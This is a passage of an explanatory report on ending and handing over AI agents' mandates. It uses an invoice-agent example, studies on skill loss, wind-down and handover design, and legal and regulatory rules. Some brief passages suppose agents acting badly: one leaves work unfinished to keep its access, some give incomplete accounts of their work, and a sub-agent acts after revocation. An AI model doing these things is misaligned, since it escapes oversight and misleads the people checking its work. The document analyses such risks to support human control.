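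On the final task, the students who had used the agent did slightly better overall, partly because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, the students who had used the agent did worse. In a company, an agent can likewise leave a person with a better product to take over but a weaker understanding of how it works. Whether the better product outweighs the weaker understanding probably depends on how much of the product that person has to change.

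It is also hard to tell from finished work who can take it over. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students, but understood less of it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people did worse later without AI than their results with it suggested. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may come from weaker solvers asking more often.

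Students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, while those whose agent wrote simpler code tended to understand more. These are only associations, but they suggest that a company could make it easier for people to take over from its agents by having the agents write simpler code, even if that code runs slightly slower.

Balepur and colleagues did not test a handover in the middle of a task. Their students had set the goal, written the prompts and been present for the whole session, which lasted less than an hour. Someone who inherits an agent's overnight work has done none of this and would probably understand less than the students did. The students were also working on a small game for course credit, and professionals may read code more carefully when their employer depends on it.

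Surveys can show when people expect to step in, but measuring how well they do the work afterwards takes an experiment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) covers how developers delegate to coding agents, why they intervene and when they want an agent to check in. It cites an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which people with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk said they would accept more autonomy.

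### Skills that never form

The finance manager once knew how to reconcile invoices by hand, but a junior colleague who joined in October may have only ever watched the agent do it. Bainbridge was worried about this newer generation of workers. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert gets worse through lack of practice, from never-skilling, when a novice never becomes good.

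In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.738). That is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs when an agent hands back faulty work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

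How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The table gives the six patterns that Shen and Tamkin identified from screen recordings, with scores from Anthropic's account of the study:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
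| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row let the assistant write the code, as the four in the first row did, but then spent a few minutes asking how it worked. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so the table can't prove that asking questions caused the higher scores. Any company could test this cheaply by having people question an agent about its work before they need to take it over.

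Other studies have found similar effects, with some exceptions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but made them worse at later work without it (*d* of about −0.42), mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

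Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The elite programmers may use AI differently, or they may be people who would improve anyway.

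Shen and Tamkin studied people using a chat assistant, not an agent. They expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this. They gave the quiz straight after the task, so it measured what people had learned that day, not whether an experienced bookkeeper would lose her skills over 77 days.

### Monday morning

Digital work usually gives people more time than a car or a plane does. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and that if stopping is easy and cheap, the simplest response to a fault is an automatic shutdown. If the office closes for New Year's Day, forty invoices left unmatched on Thursday 31 December 2026 can wait until the manager looks at them on the morning of Monday 4 January.

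Other jobs, such as moving a customer database or blocking an attack on the company's network, can't stop so easily. Even stopping work on invoices can cause problems, because other systems keep running over the weekend. If the company pays its suppliers automatically on Saturday, it may use accounts that the agent had only partly corrected.

The manager also has more history to absorb than a driver does. A driver can see most of what they need to know through the windshield, but the balances on the manager's screen don't show how the agent arrived at them. If the agent has posted 800 entries and she spends 30 seconds on each, she needs six hours and 40 minutes to read them, and she would still have to find out which suppliers the agent contacted and which explanations it ruled out. She could read a summary from the agent, but she would be relying on its own account of work that she is supposed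 to check. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study also had summaries from their agent, and still understood their code poorly.

Some of OpenAI's researchers run 16 or more agents in parallel, so several may return work at once. If 16 tasks came back to one person on the same evening, and each needed the 15 to 30 minutes that the operators Bainbridge described took to get a feel for the plant, catching up would take four to eight hours. This is a rough estimate, since a week of an agent's work may take much longer to understand than the state of a plant. The problem is likely at the end of a quarter or a year, when many approvals expire together, so staggering the end dates would help.

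A car that needs a person to take over alerts someone in the driver's seat, but an AI agent's mission can expire when nobody is at work, and an email about it may sit unread for three days. If the manager has left the company, perhaps nobody will read it.

Unlike the icing of a probe, an expiry date is known weeks in advance. The manager can match a few of the difficult invoices herself on 29 December, while the agent still has access and can answer questions about what it has tried. A revocation may come without notice. When she revoked the mission in November because of the duplicate supplier records, she at least knew what was wrong, but a colleague who had to finish the work that afternoon would have started with almost no information.

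## What should happen when an agent's mandate ends?

An agent's mandate is the authority it holds for one mission. An authorization server can end that authority at a set time, such as midnight on 31 December, but the agent may then be halfway through changing a set of accounts.

Suppose the company has an old record and a current record for the same supplier, with an unpaid $480 invoice under the old one. The invoice agent moves the debt with two linked entries. The first adds the $480 debt to the current record, and the second removes it from the old one. If the agent loses its access between the two, the accounts show a debt of $960, and the company's payment software pays both amounts on Saturday 2 January. The supplier would have received the right sum if the agent had never started.

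If an agent's mandate ends while it is replacing one record of a supplier's debt with another, the supplier could be paid twice. To make this less likely, the agent can submit both changes as one batch if the accounting system can post both or neither. Otherwise, it should remove the old record before adding the new one. An interruption would then leave the supplier unpaid for a few days, which is easier to correct than a double payment. Longer jobs, such as moving a customer database, rarely have such a simple fix, so the agent needs time to stop properly.

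### An orderly ending

The handover should be over hours before the deadline, which then serves only as a backstop. If the finance office works until 17:00 on Thursday 31 December, the invoice mission could end like this:

1. On 17 December, the company's software warns the manager and her deputy that two weeks remain. She can approve a new mission, arrange to finish the work by hand or let it lapse.
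2. From 11:50 on 31 December, the agent starts no new linked entries. Its longest set so far took six minutes, so this leaves a small margin before an administrator revokes the mission at 12:00.
3. By 12:30, the agent completes or reverses any set that is still open. The accounts should then be in a safe state, in which nothing gets worse if nobody touches them until Monday.
4. By 13:00, it sends the manager a handover record.
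5. By 15:00, she checks the record and accepts the remaining work under her own name. If she doesn't respond, the request goes to her deputy.
6. At 17:00, the agent's last access ends, and an administrator closes any jobs and accounts it has left behind.

The company should take the six minutes from its logs, because agents often misjudge how long their work will take.

The agent's access has to end at 17:00 whether or not anyone has accepted the work. Otherwise, a manager on holiday would extend that access by not reading her email. Until someone accepts the work, she remains responsible for the 40 unmatched invoices because she approved the mission. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared workspaces, has a similar rule for people who hand over at the end of a shift. The person leaving lists each task's status, next action and blockers, along with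 the policies in force. The software reassigns the tasks only after the next person accepts them.

If the manager revokes the mission because she distrusts the agent, the agent should get no time to wind down. Someone else then has to make the accounts safe and write the record from the accounting system's data.

### Permissions for winding down

The agent still needs some access between 12:00 and 17:00. In McGuinness's design this takes a second, narrower mission, which the manager can approve when she gets the warning on 17 December:

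| The agent may | Only for | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or reverse linked entries | Sets on a list that the accounting system fixes at 12:05 | 12:30 |
| Put payments on hold | Suppliers with an unfinished or uncertain entry | 12:30, though a hold lasts until 8 January |
| Cancel scheduled jobs and stop sub-agents | Those it created for this mission | 13:00 |
| Look up entries and answer questions | The manager and her deputy | 17:00 |

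The list waits until 12:05 because the agent's last ordinary token can stay valid for five minutes after the revocation. The accounting system has to enforce the list, or the agent could treat any new correction as leftover work.

Each permission needs its own end time because cleanup may never finish. If the agent could keep its access until it had finished, a reversal that kept failing would extend that access into the spring. An agent that gains by continuing would also have a reason to leave work unfinished. Anything left at 12:30 goes into the record for a person to handle.

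### Entries with no clear result

At 11:58, the agent sends a request to remove the old $480 debt and gets no reply. The accounting system may have refused the request, posted the entry or left it in a queue. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, explain why the obvious responses can all go wrong:

- Sending the request again may remove the debt twice.
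- A search that finds no entry doesn't settle the matter, because the first request may still go through.
- If the agent reverses the other half of the pair and the delayed request then posts, the accounts will show no debt at all.

Some services let the sender attach an *idempotency key*, a code that makes the service ignore repeats of the same request. The agent can then resend the request safely until the key expires. If the key lasts 24 hours, the agent can safely retry on Thursday afternoon, but the manager can't on Monday.

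Zhu and colleagues tested recovery on simulated faults. Two language models worked through 58 pairs of runs, with only the available evidence in one run of each pair and a planning program's suggested next step added in the other. The evidence could confirm completion in 9 runs without the suggestions and 30 with them. In a separate test on 37 cases without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28. A company may therefore do well enough with fixed recovery rules, though nobody tested such rules as advice to a model. The software also had a list of everything that could have gone wrong, which a real company wouldn't have. Even so, many cases ended without a confirmed completion, and a person has to take those over.

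### If nobody responds

Other fields have had to decide what a machine should do when it needs a person and nobody answers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver, at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Its first version took effect in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

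When the car needs the driver to take over, it requests this with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and keeps driving while it waits. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum-risk maneuver*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights, brakes gently and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car stays there until a person moves it.

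Some drivers in simulator studies took more than ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, so the car has to be able to stop without them. When the point where automated driving ends is known in advance, such as a highway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit, takes another nine seconds and 163 meters, so the request has to come at least 524 meters before the exit. Likewise, an agent's last warning has to come early enough to cover at least the time people are given to respond plus the time the agent needs to reach a safe state before the deadline.

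The regulation has two other rules that suit agents. A car that can change lanes should avoid starting a lane change if a takeover request is due during the manoeuvre. And during a takeover request, a hand on the wheel counts as a response only if the car also detects that the driver is paying attention, for example by looking at the road. The driver can also override the system by steering, or switch it off. Clicking "accept" on an unread handover record is like holding the wheel without paying attention, and should not count as a response.

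The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches pilots to hand over control in a three-part exchange. One pilot says "You have the flight controls," the other answers "I have the flight controls," and the first repeats "You have the flight controls." If no answer comes, the first pilot keeps flying. An agent whose authority has expired can't keep working until someone takes over, so it has to be able to stop safely by itself.

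A drone that loses its radio link follows instructions its operator loaded before takeoff. Many consumer drones climb to a set height, fly back to their starting point and land. Larger unmanned aircraft may circle for a while in case the signal returns, then follow a planned route to a landing site. The plan can be wrong for the place, since a drone that returns at 30 meters will hit a 40-meter building in its path. It can also become wrong with time, as when an agent's plan is to reverse an open accounting entry, which is usually safe in October but may be wrong after the auditors have closed the quarter.

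Spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the spacecraft treats the silence as a possible fault in its equipment and tries a stored list of remedies, such as switching to a spare receiver. In April 1978, controllers went a week without sending Voyager 2 a command. Although its main receiver was working, the spacecraft switched to its backup, which turned out to be faulty. It later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good, and controllers have had to work with the faulty backup ever since. A company should therefore rehearse its fallback before it needs it, including what the deputy does when the manager doesn't respond.

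### What hospitals learned about handovers

People hand work to other people in hospitals several times a day, and researchers have measured the effect on errors. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied trainee doctors in nine children's hospital programs in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned to structure each handover around the letters I-PASS:

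- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans
- Synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

The program also included a two-hour workshop, practice sessions, and senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback. Each hospital collected data for six months before the program and for six months after a half-year introduction:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
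|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% across 10,740 admissions. Non-preventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. A spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

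The study compared each hospital before and after the program and had no randomized control group, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to the result. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and medication errors did not change significantly across the nine combined. Starmer and colleagues also couldn't tell which part of the program mattered most, so a company that copies the five headings but skips the training may not get the same result.

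I would still borrow contingency plans and repeating back from the doctors' handovers. Having the manager say in her own words what she will do first and which results are uncertain lets both her and the agent's software check whether she has understood. Two and a half minutes won't be enough, though, because she is taking over 77 days of work, while the doctors took over patients in familiar wards from colleagues they could question.

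### A handover record for the invoice mission

The agent's record, sent at 13:00 on 31 December, could be as short as this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reversible, with a deadline | Payments to one supplier are on hold until 8 January. After that, the payment software may pay the same $480 twice unless someone corrects the accounts. |
| Uncertain | The agent sent a request at 11:58 to remove $480 from that supplier's old record and got no reply. Check with the accounts team before sending it again. |
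| Done | 1,160 of 1,200 invoices matched; 800 entries posted (list attached) |
| Unfinished | 40 invoices: 31 without a purchase order and 9 with disputed amounts |
| Promised to others | The purchasing team expects an answer on invoice 2207 by 6 January. |
| Limits in force | Nobody may correct the 9 disputed invoices until the auditors approve. |
| Access still live | Winding-down mission until 17:00; a saved password for a supplier's website, with no end date; a nightly export that the agent couldn't cancel |

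The deadline comes first because it is the entry most likely to cost money if the manager doesn't read it. The hold makes it safe to leave everything until Monday.

Whoever takes over from an agent needs to know what work is finished, so that they don't repeat it. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes an invoice task that changes hands after the payment has gone out. The successor has to keep the completed payment and finish only what remains. The paper's method preserves earlier choices without evaluating whether they were wise. A person who takes over should review those choices, especially if the agent lost its mandate because of a mistake.

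Limits need exact wording because "Nobody may correct these until the auditors approve" can easily become "consider checking with the auditors" in a summary. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this kind of weakening in handovers between AI agents. One agent reads the full rules and identifies what is blocking a task, another writes the handover, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full rules. Under the study's baseline policy, a stated blocker stops the action but a caveat doesn't. The safest approach is to have software copy each limit word for word from the company's policy.

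Good notes save effort, at least for agents. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had other agents finish the work. Each successor got the same files, either alone or with one of three accounts of what had happened. These are the results when the same model, Qwen, took over:

| What the successor received | Median number of steps and tool results | Tasks solved |
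|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and the full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and a free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% |

Two other models also needed fewer steps with any of the three accounts. Qwen solved slightly more tasks with the notes, but the difference could be due to chance. The notes, which used fixed headings, did no better than free-form summaries here, so the reason to use headings is that a missing one is easy to spot. The full log saved the most effort, but it brought the opening prompt to about 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 for the notes. A finance manager would need hours to read that much text, which an agent can read in moments. KC and Budathoki didn't test handovers to people.

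### Checking the record against the logs

Because the agent wrote the record, the record may contain the same mistakes as the work. KC and Budathoki told each successor to treat the notes as historical evidence and not to rely on them before inspecting the files. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a design for engineering work in which a handover record consists mostly of references to facts in a separate store that messages between agents cannot rewrite. Under this design, whoever receives the work rechecks the evidence and obtains fresh authority instead of inheriting the first agent's permissions.

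The manager should start from the logs, because checking only the items in the record can't reveal what the agent left out. The accounting system can list every entry that carries the mission's identifier. If it lists 803 entries and the record lists 800, she has three to investigate. The authorization server can show which tokens and sub-agents were active, and the email system can show whom the agent emailed. These logs are better evidence than the agent's own history because other systems produced them. Regulation No. 157 follows the same principle by requiring a car to store the time of every takeover request, the reason for it, and how the driver took over.

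Matching totals don't show that the entries are right. Reading all 800 would take the manager most of a working day, while reading a random sample of 60 would take half an hour. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if only one of the 800 is wrong, the chance falls to 7.5%. She should therefore read every uncertain or unusual entry and sample the rest.

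### Taking over in existing products

Developers' documentation from 2025 describes several ways to take over from an agent. For example, OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, had a takeover mode in which the user controlled the browser to log in or enter payment details. The agent didn't take screenshots of what the user typed, which protected passwords but left a gap in the agent's later account of the session.

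Claude Code let a user interrupt it by pressing Escape and then rewind the project to an earlier checkpoint. Rewinding restored files that the agent had changed with its editing tools but didn't undo changes made through shell commands. If the agent had deleted a database from the command line, rewinding would restore the user's code but not the database.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent worked on a separate copy of the code and opened a draft pull request, a proposed change that people review before it joins the main version. If the agent stopped halfway, the main version was unaffected. Its unfinished work is the easiest of the three to take over safely, but this approach works only where a person can keep unfinished work separate from the version in use. The invoice agent could similarly prepare entries as drafts for the manager to post.

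These features mostly help a user who is already at the screen. People still have to decide who takes over when a mission expires on a public holiday, and get a colleague to accept responsibility for the remaining work.

### What the agent leaves behind

After 17:00, the agent has no tokens, but some of what it set up may keep running. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks. This information includes memories, permissions, credentials, unfinished commitments and instructions to act when something happens. Researchers have paid more attention to how agents collect and retrieve it than to how they give it up.

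Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they often run under a different account. If the invoice agent set up a nightly export of unpaid invoices, the company's scheduling software may keep running it with the software's own credentials. Sub-agents can't get new tokens after the mission ends, but a sub-agent that works on local files may keep running. An administrator has to find and stop these jobs.

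Stored memory can affect the next mission. Suppose the agent noted in November that small discrepancies with one supplier were harmless. A new agent that starts on the fourth-quarter invoices with the same memory may skip discrepancies that now matter. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks the summary higher, and that a deleted record may survive in a summary made from it. The company should keep a sealed copy of the memory for the auditors and let the next agent use only notes that a person has reviewed.

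The agent may also have opened accounts, for example on a supplier's website. If the company deletes one immediately, it could lose its order history, so someone should first take over the account, change the password and save the records. These accounts are much easier to find if the company's software labels every job, account and sub-agent with the mission's identifier when the agent creates it. Each can then get the mission's end date by default, and anyone who wants to keep it longer has to give a reason.

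Some agents no longer have anyone to hand work back to. If the manager left in November and nobody took over her missions, the warning on 17 December goes to a closed mailbox. A company can catch this by checking its list of agents against its staff records every night. It could suspend any agent without a current owner, give the department 30 days to name one, and retire the agent if it doesn't. Suspending the agent first is better than retiring it immediately because someone may depend on the work without knowing that an agent does it. A payroll clerk who calls the next morning about a missing report, for example, could become the new owner.

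## What do law, military rules and AI governance frameworks require?

Companies have long had to deal with people who keep acting for them after their authority has ended. Suppose a purchasing manager leaves the company on Friday and orders 200 chairs from a regular supplier on Monday. Either the company or the supplier has to bear the loss, and which one does usually depends on whether the supplier had heard that the manager had left.

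American lawyers often start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of court-made rules. Courts often follow it, but it isn't binding. In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal.

### How authority ends between people

Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done. The Restatement lists several ways for it to end:

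- The period that the two agreed on runs out, or the agent finishes the task.
- The principal revokes the authority or the agent gives it up, which takes effect once the other has notice.
- Circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree.

Under the last rule, an agent should recognize when the reason for its authority has gone. The language models in Santos-Grueiro's experiments usually failed to do this unless they were given a notice.

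*Apparent authority* exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable. A supplier that had taken the purchasing manager's orders for years could probably make the company pay for the chairs if it hadn't heard that the manager's authority had ended, but probably not if it had received a letter on Friday saying so.

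German law has a similar rule for written powers of attorney. Under section 172 of the German Civil Code, if an agent shows an outsider a signed document from the principal, the power remains valid for that outsider until the principal gets the document back or has it declared void. This doesn't apply if the outsider knows, or ought to know, that the power has ended. An access token resembles such a document because a service accepts it at face value, but every token contains an expiry time.

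### Telling suppliers that a mandate has ended

Suppose the invoice agent has been emailing a supplier from a company address since October and settling small discrepancies. The finance manager revokes the mission at 10:00 on 3 November. The authorization server is updated immediately, but nobody tells the supplier. At 10:03, a sub-agent uses a saved password to accept a $480 claim on the supplier's website.

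If the ordinary rules of agency applied, the supplier would have a good argument. The company gave the agent an email address and an account, then honored the agent's agreements for a month. The agent's own claim of authority would count for much less, because the supplier's belief in that authority has to come from something the company did.

The company could reduce this risk by stating the limits in the agent's first message, for example that the agent may agree to corrections of up to $500 until 31 December 2026. A supplier that has read this can't reasonably rely on a message the agent sends in January 2027. The company therefore doesn't need to send a second message when the authority ends, just as it doesn't need to revoke a token that has expired.

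A company that revokes an agent's authority also needs to write to everyone the agent has dealt with, using the email logs to find them. It should close the mailbox and accounts that made the agent look authorized. If a supplier uses its own software, the company could let that software query the mission's state. A supplier that ignored the query would then find its reliance on the agent's authority harder to defend.

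The law is less clear about the five minutes in which a revoked token still works. A service could argue that the company should bear the loss because it chose to issue tokens that others may accept without checking for revocation. The company could reply that the service knew about the delay and could have checked. It would be better for them to settle this in their contract than in court.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

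Lawyers dispute whether these rules apply to software. A comment in the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because a program isn't a legal person. But Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should apply agency law to software that makes contracts.

The choice between treating an AI system as a legal agent and treating it as an instrument affects what a company can argue after a mandate ends. Under agency law, the company could claim that the agent had no authority after 31 December and that the supplier knew this. If the system is only an instrument, its messages are the company's own, and the company can't easily disown them by pointing to an internal expiry date. The supplier's knowledge of the date could still matter, since someone who knows an offer is unauthorized has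 a weak claim to have relied on it.

Existing law holds companies responsible for much of what their software does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither the act nor the ruling deals with an expired mandate, but under either one, a company is safer if the people its agent deals with know when the agent's authority ends.

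### Time limits on weapons

The US military has had a rule on time frames for autonomous systems since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

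For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy radars inside a ten-kilometer square between 14:00 and 14:30. If it has found none by 14:30, it has to stop the attack or ask whether to continue. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't ask, so it has to stop. Its authority therefore ends unless someone extends it, as an agent's does when its token expires. The directive lets the commander choose the time limit and sets no maximum.

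Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, compared this text with the 2012 version. The earlier rule limited only time, while the new one also limits area. But the department also replaced the duty to "ensure" these results with a duty to provide sufficient confidence in them, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

A time limit doesn't guarantee that the facts behind an order still hold. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The drones may still be within the commander's time and area limits, but the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. The essay calls it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the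 tanks one by one.

The directive sets no fixed end date, however, for approval of the weapon itself. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Shajari's design for agents also uses revalidation by event.

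The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The general rule on time and area still applies, but the waiver can remove the step where officials check that a design follows it. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping this kind of waiver and for leaving key terms ambiguous. It also noted that the directive itself is valid for at most ten years.

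### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force, but it may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department, which it calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. No public report of a new version had appeared by early October, though an update could have gone unreported.

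Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department a week after the order. He said the existing rules ensure that weapons allow for termination and have geographic limits, and warned that a rushed update could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He asked for answers by 26 June.

The memorandum also requires contracts or other safeguards to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A supplier that enforced an end date from its own servers would be able to do this, so the government would have to control how any time limit is enforced. The memorandum does set a time limit on one kind of permission. An exception that lets an agency keep working with a supplier that has repeatedly broken the new policy can last no more than a year.

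None of this would apply to the invoice agent. The directive covers only weapon systems and expressly excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not apply even to a military agent that orders spare parts or breaks into an enemy network.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, it called for a ban on those that act unpredictably or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on how long, where and on what scale they operate, so that a person can exercise judgment over each attack. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

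The Red Cross and the US military both link time to area. The American rule requires an attack to stay within what the commander intended, which could be a very long attack over a very large area. The Red Cross bases its position on how much a person can foresee and control, which would rule out some long attacks even if the commander intended them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Draft texts have included limits on how long and over what area the weapons may operate. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security reported in July that states had not met the main goals, partly because they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The expert group conducting the talks works by consensus, so a single government can block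 a text. Its mandate runs to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

The same treaty already contains a firm expiry rule for a much simpler weapon, the anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Neither mechanism needs a radio link or a decision by anyone on the ground. Governments could agree on the rule partly because a mine's working life is easy to measure, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for whether an operator still has control over an autonomous weapon.

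### Stop buttons in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

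Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people have the power to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't set an end date or require anyone to renew an approval. An agent that screens job applicants could comply with it while running for years on a decision that nobody has revisited. Article 26 goes further by requiring organizations to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but that duty depends on someone noticing the risk.

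Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit checks on individuals, to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. An agent that only reconciles a company's invoices probably falls into neither group.

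The Act does impose time limits in a few places. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public need approval from a judge or an independent authority, which must limit the use to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an urgent case, the police may start first but must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data. These rules have applied since February 2025.

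The certificates that outside bodies issue for some high-risk systems also expire, after at most four or five years depending on the kind of system, and extending one requires a new assessment. This is closer to the renewal a finance manager should carry out than anything in Article 14. But companies can assess many high-risk systems themselves, without a certificate, and four years is a long time for software that may change every month.

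### Guidance for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is non-binding guidance, deals with agents' authority more directly. According to the summary of version 1.5 (published on 20 May 2026) in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), the framework recommends that an agent's authorizations be narrow, non-transferable, bound to a time or a session, and within the permissions of the person who grants them. It also recommends that companies record each delegation.

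The word "or" leaves a large gap, because a session can outlast its approval, as in McGuinness's coding example. A company that binds an authorization only to a session should also limit the session's length. In a technical draft, Kroehl proposes a stricter rule that every mandate must have a start and an end time. The draft's example lasts eight hours. Kroehl cites Singapore's framework in support, but the requirement that every mandate have an end time is Kroehl's own.

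The framework also includes a case study from the company Terminal 3. Before each cycle of work, a person gives the agent a signed credential that lists the records it may use, the limits that apply and a maximum amount. Kroehl describes the design as requiring a fresh approval each time. Approval fatigue could weaken that protection.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organizations to assign responsibility for shutting off AI systems that don't perform as intended, and to plan how to retire systems safely. It sets no maximum period for an agent's authority.

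NIST's older security catalog, *Special Publication 800-53*, contains a stronger rule. Federal agencies must follow a version of the catalog for their information systems. For systems of moderate or high importance, they must automatically remove or disable temporary accounts after a set period, and disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone or have been inactive for too long. Each agency chooses the periods. NIST wrote these controls for accounts in general, including those that software uses, so they should apply to an agent with its own account. They wouldn't cut off an agent that uses a current employee's account.

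National cyber agencies have paid more attention to what happens when AI fails. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers systems that control physical equipment such as power plants. The agencies recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions and designing AI to fail without disrupting essential operations. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

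### Who covers the handover?

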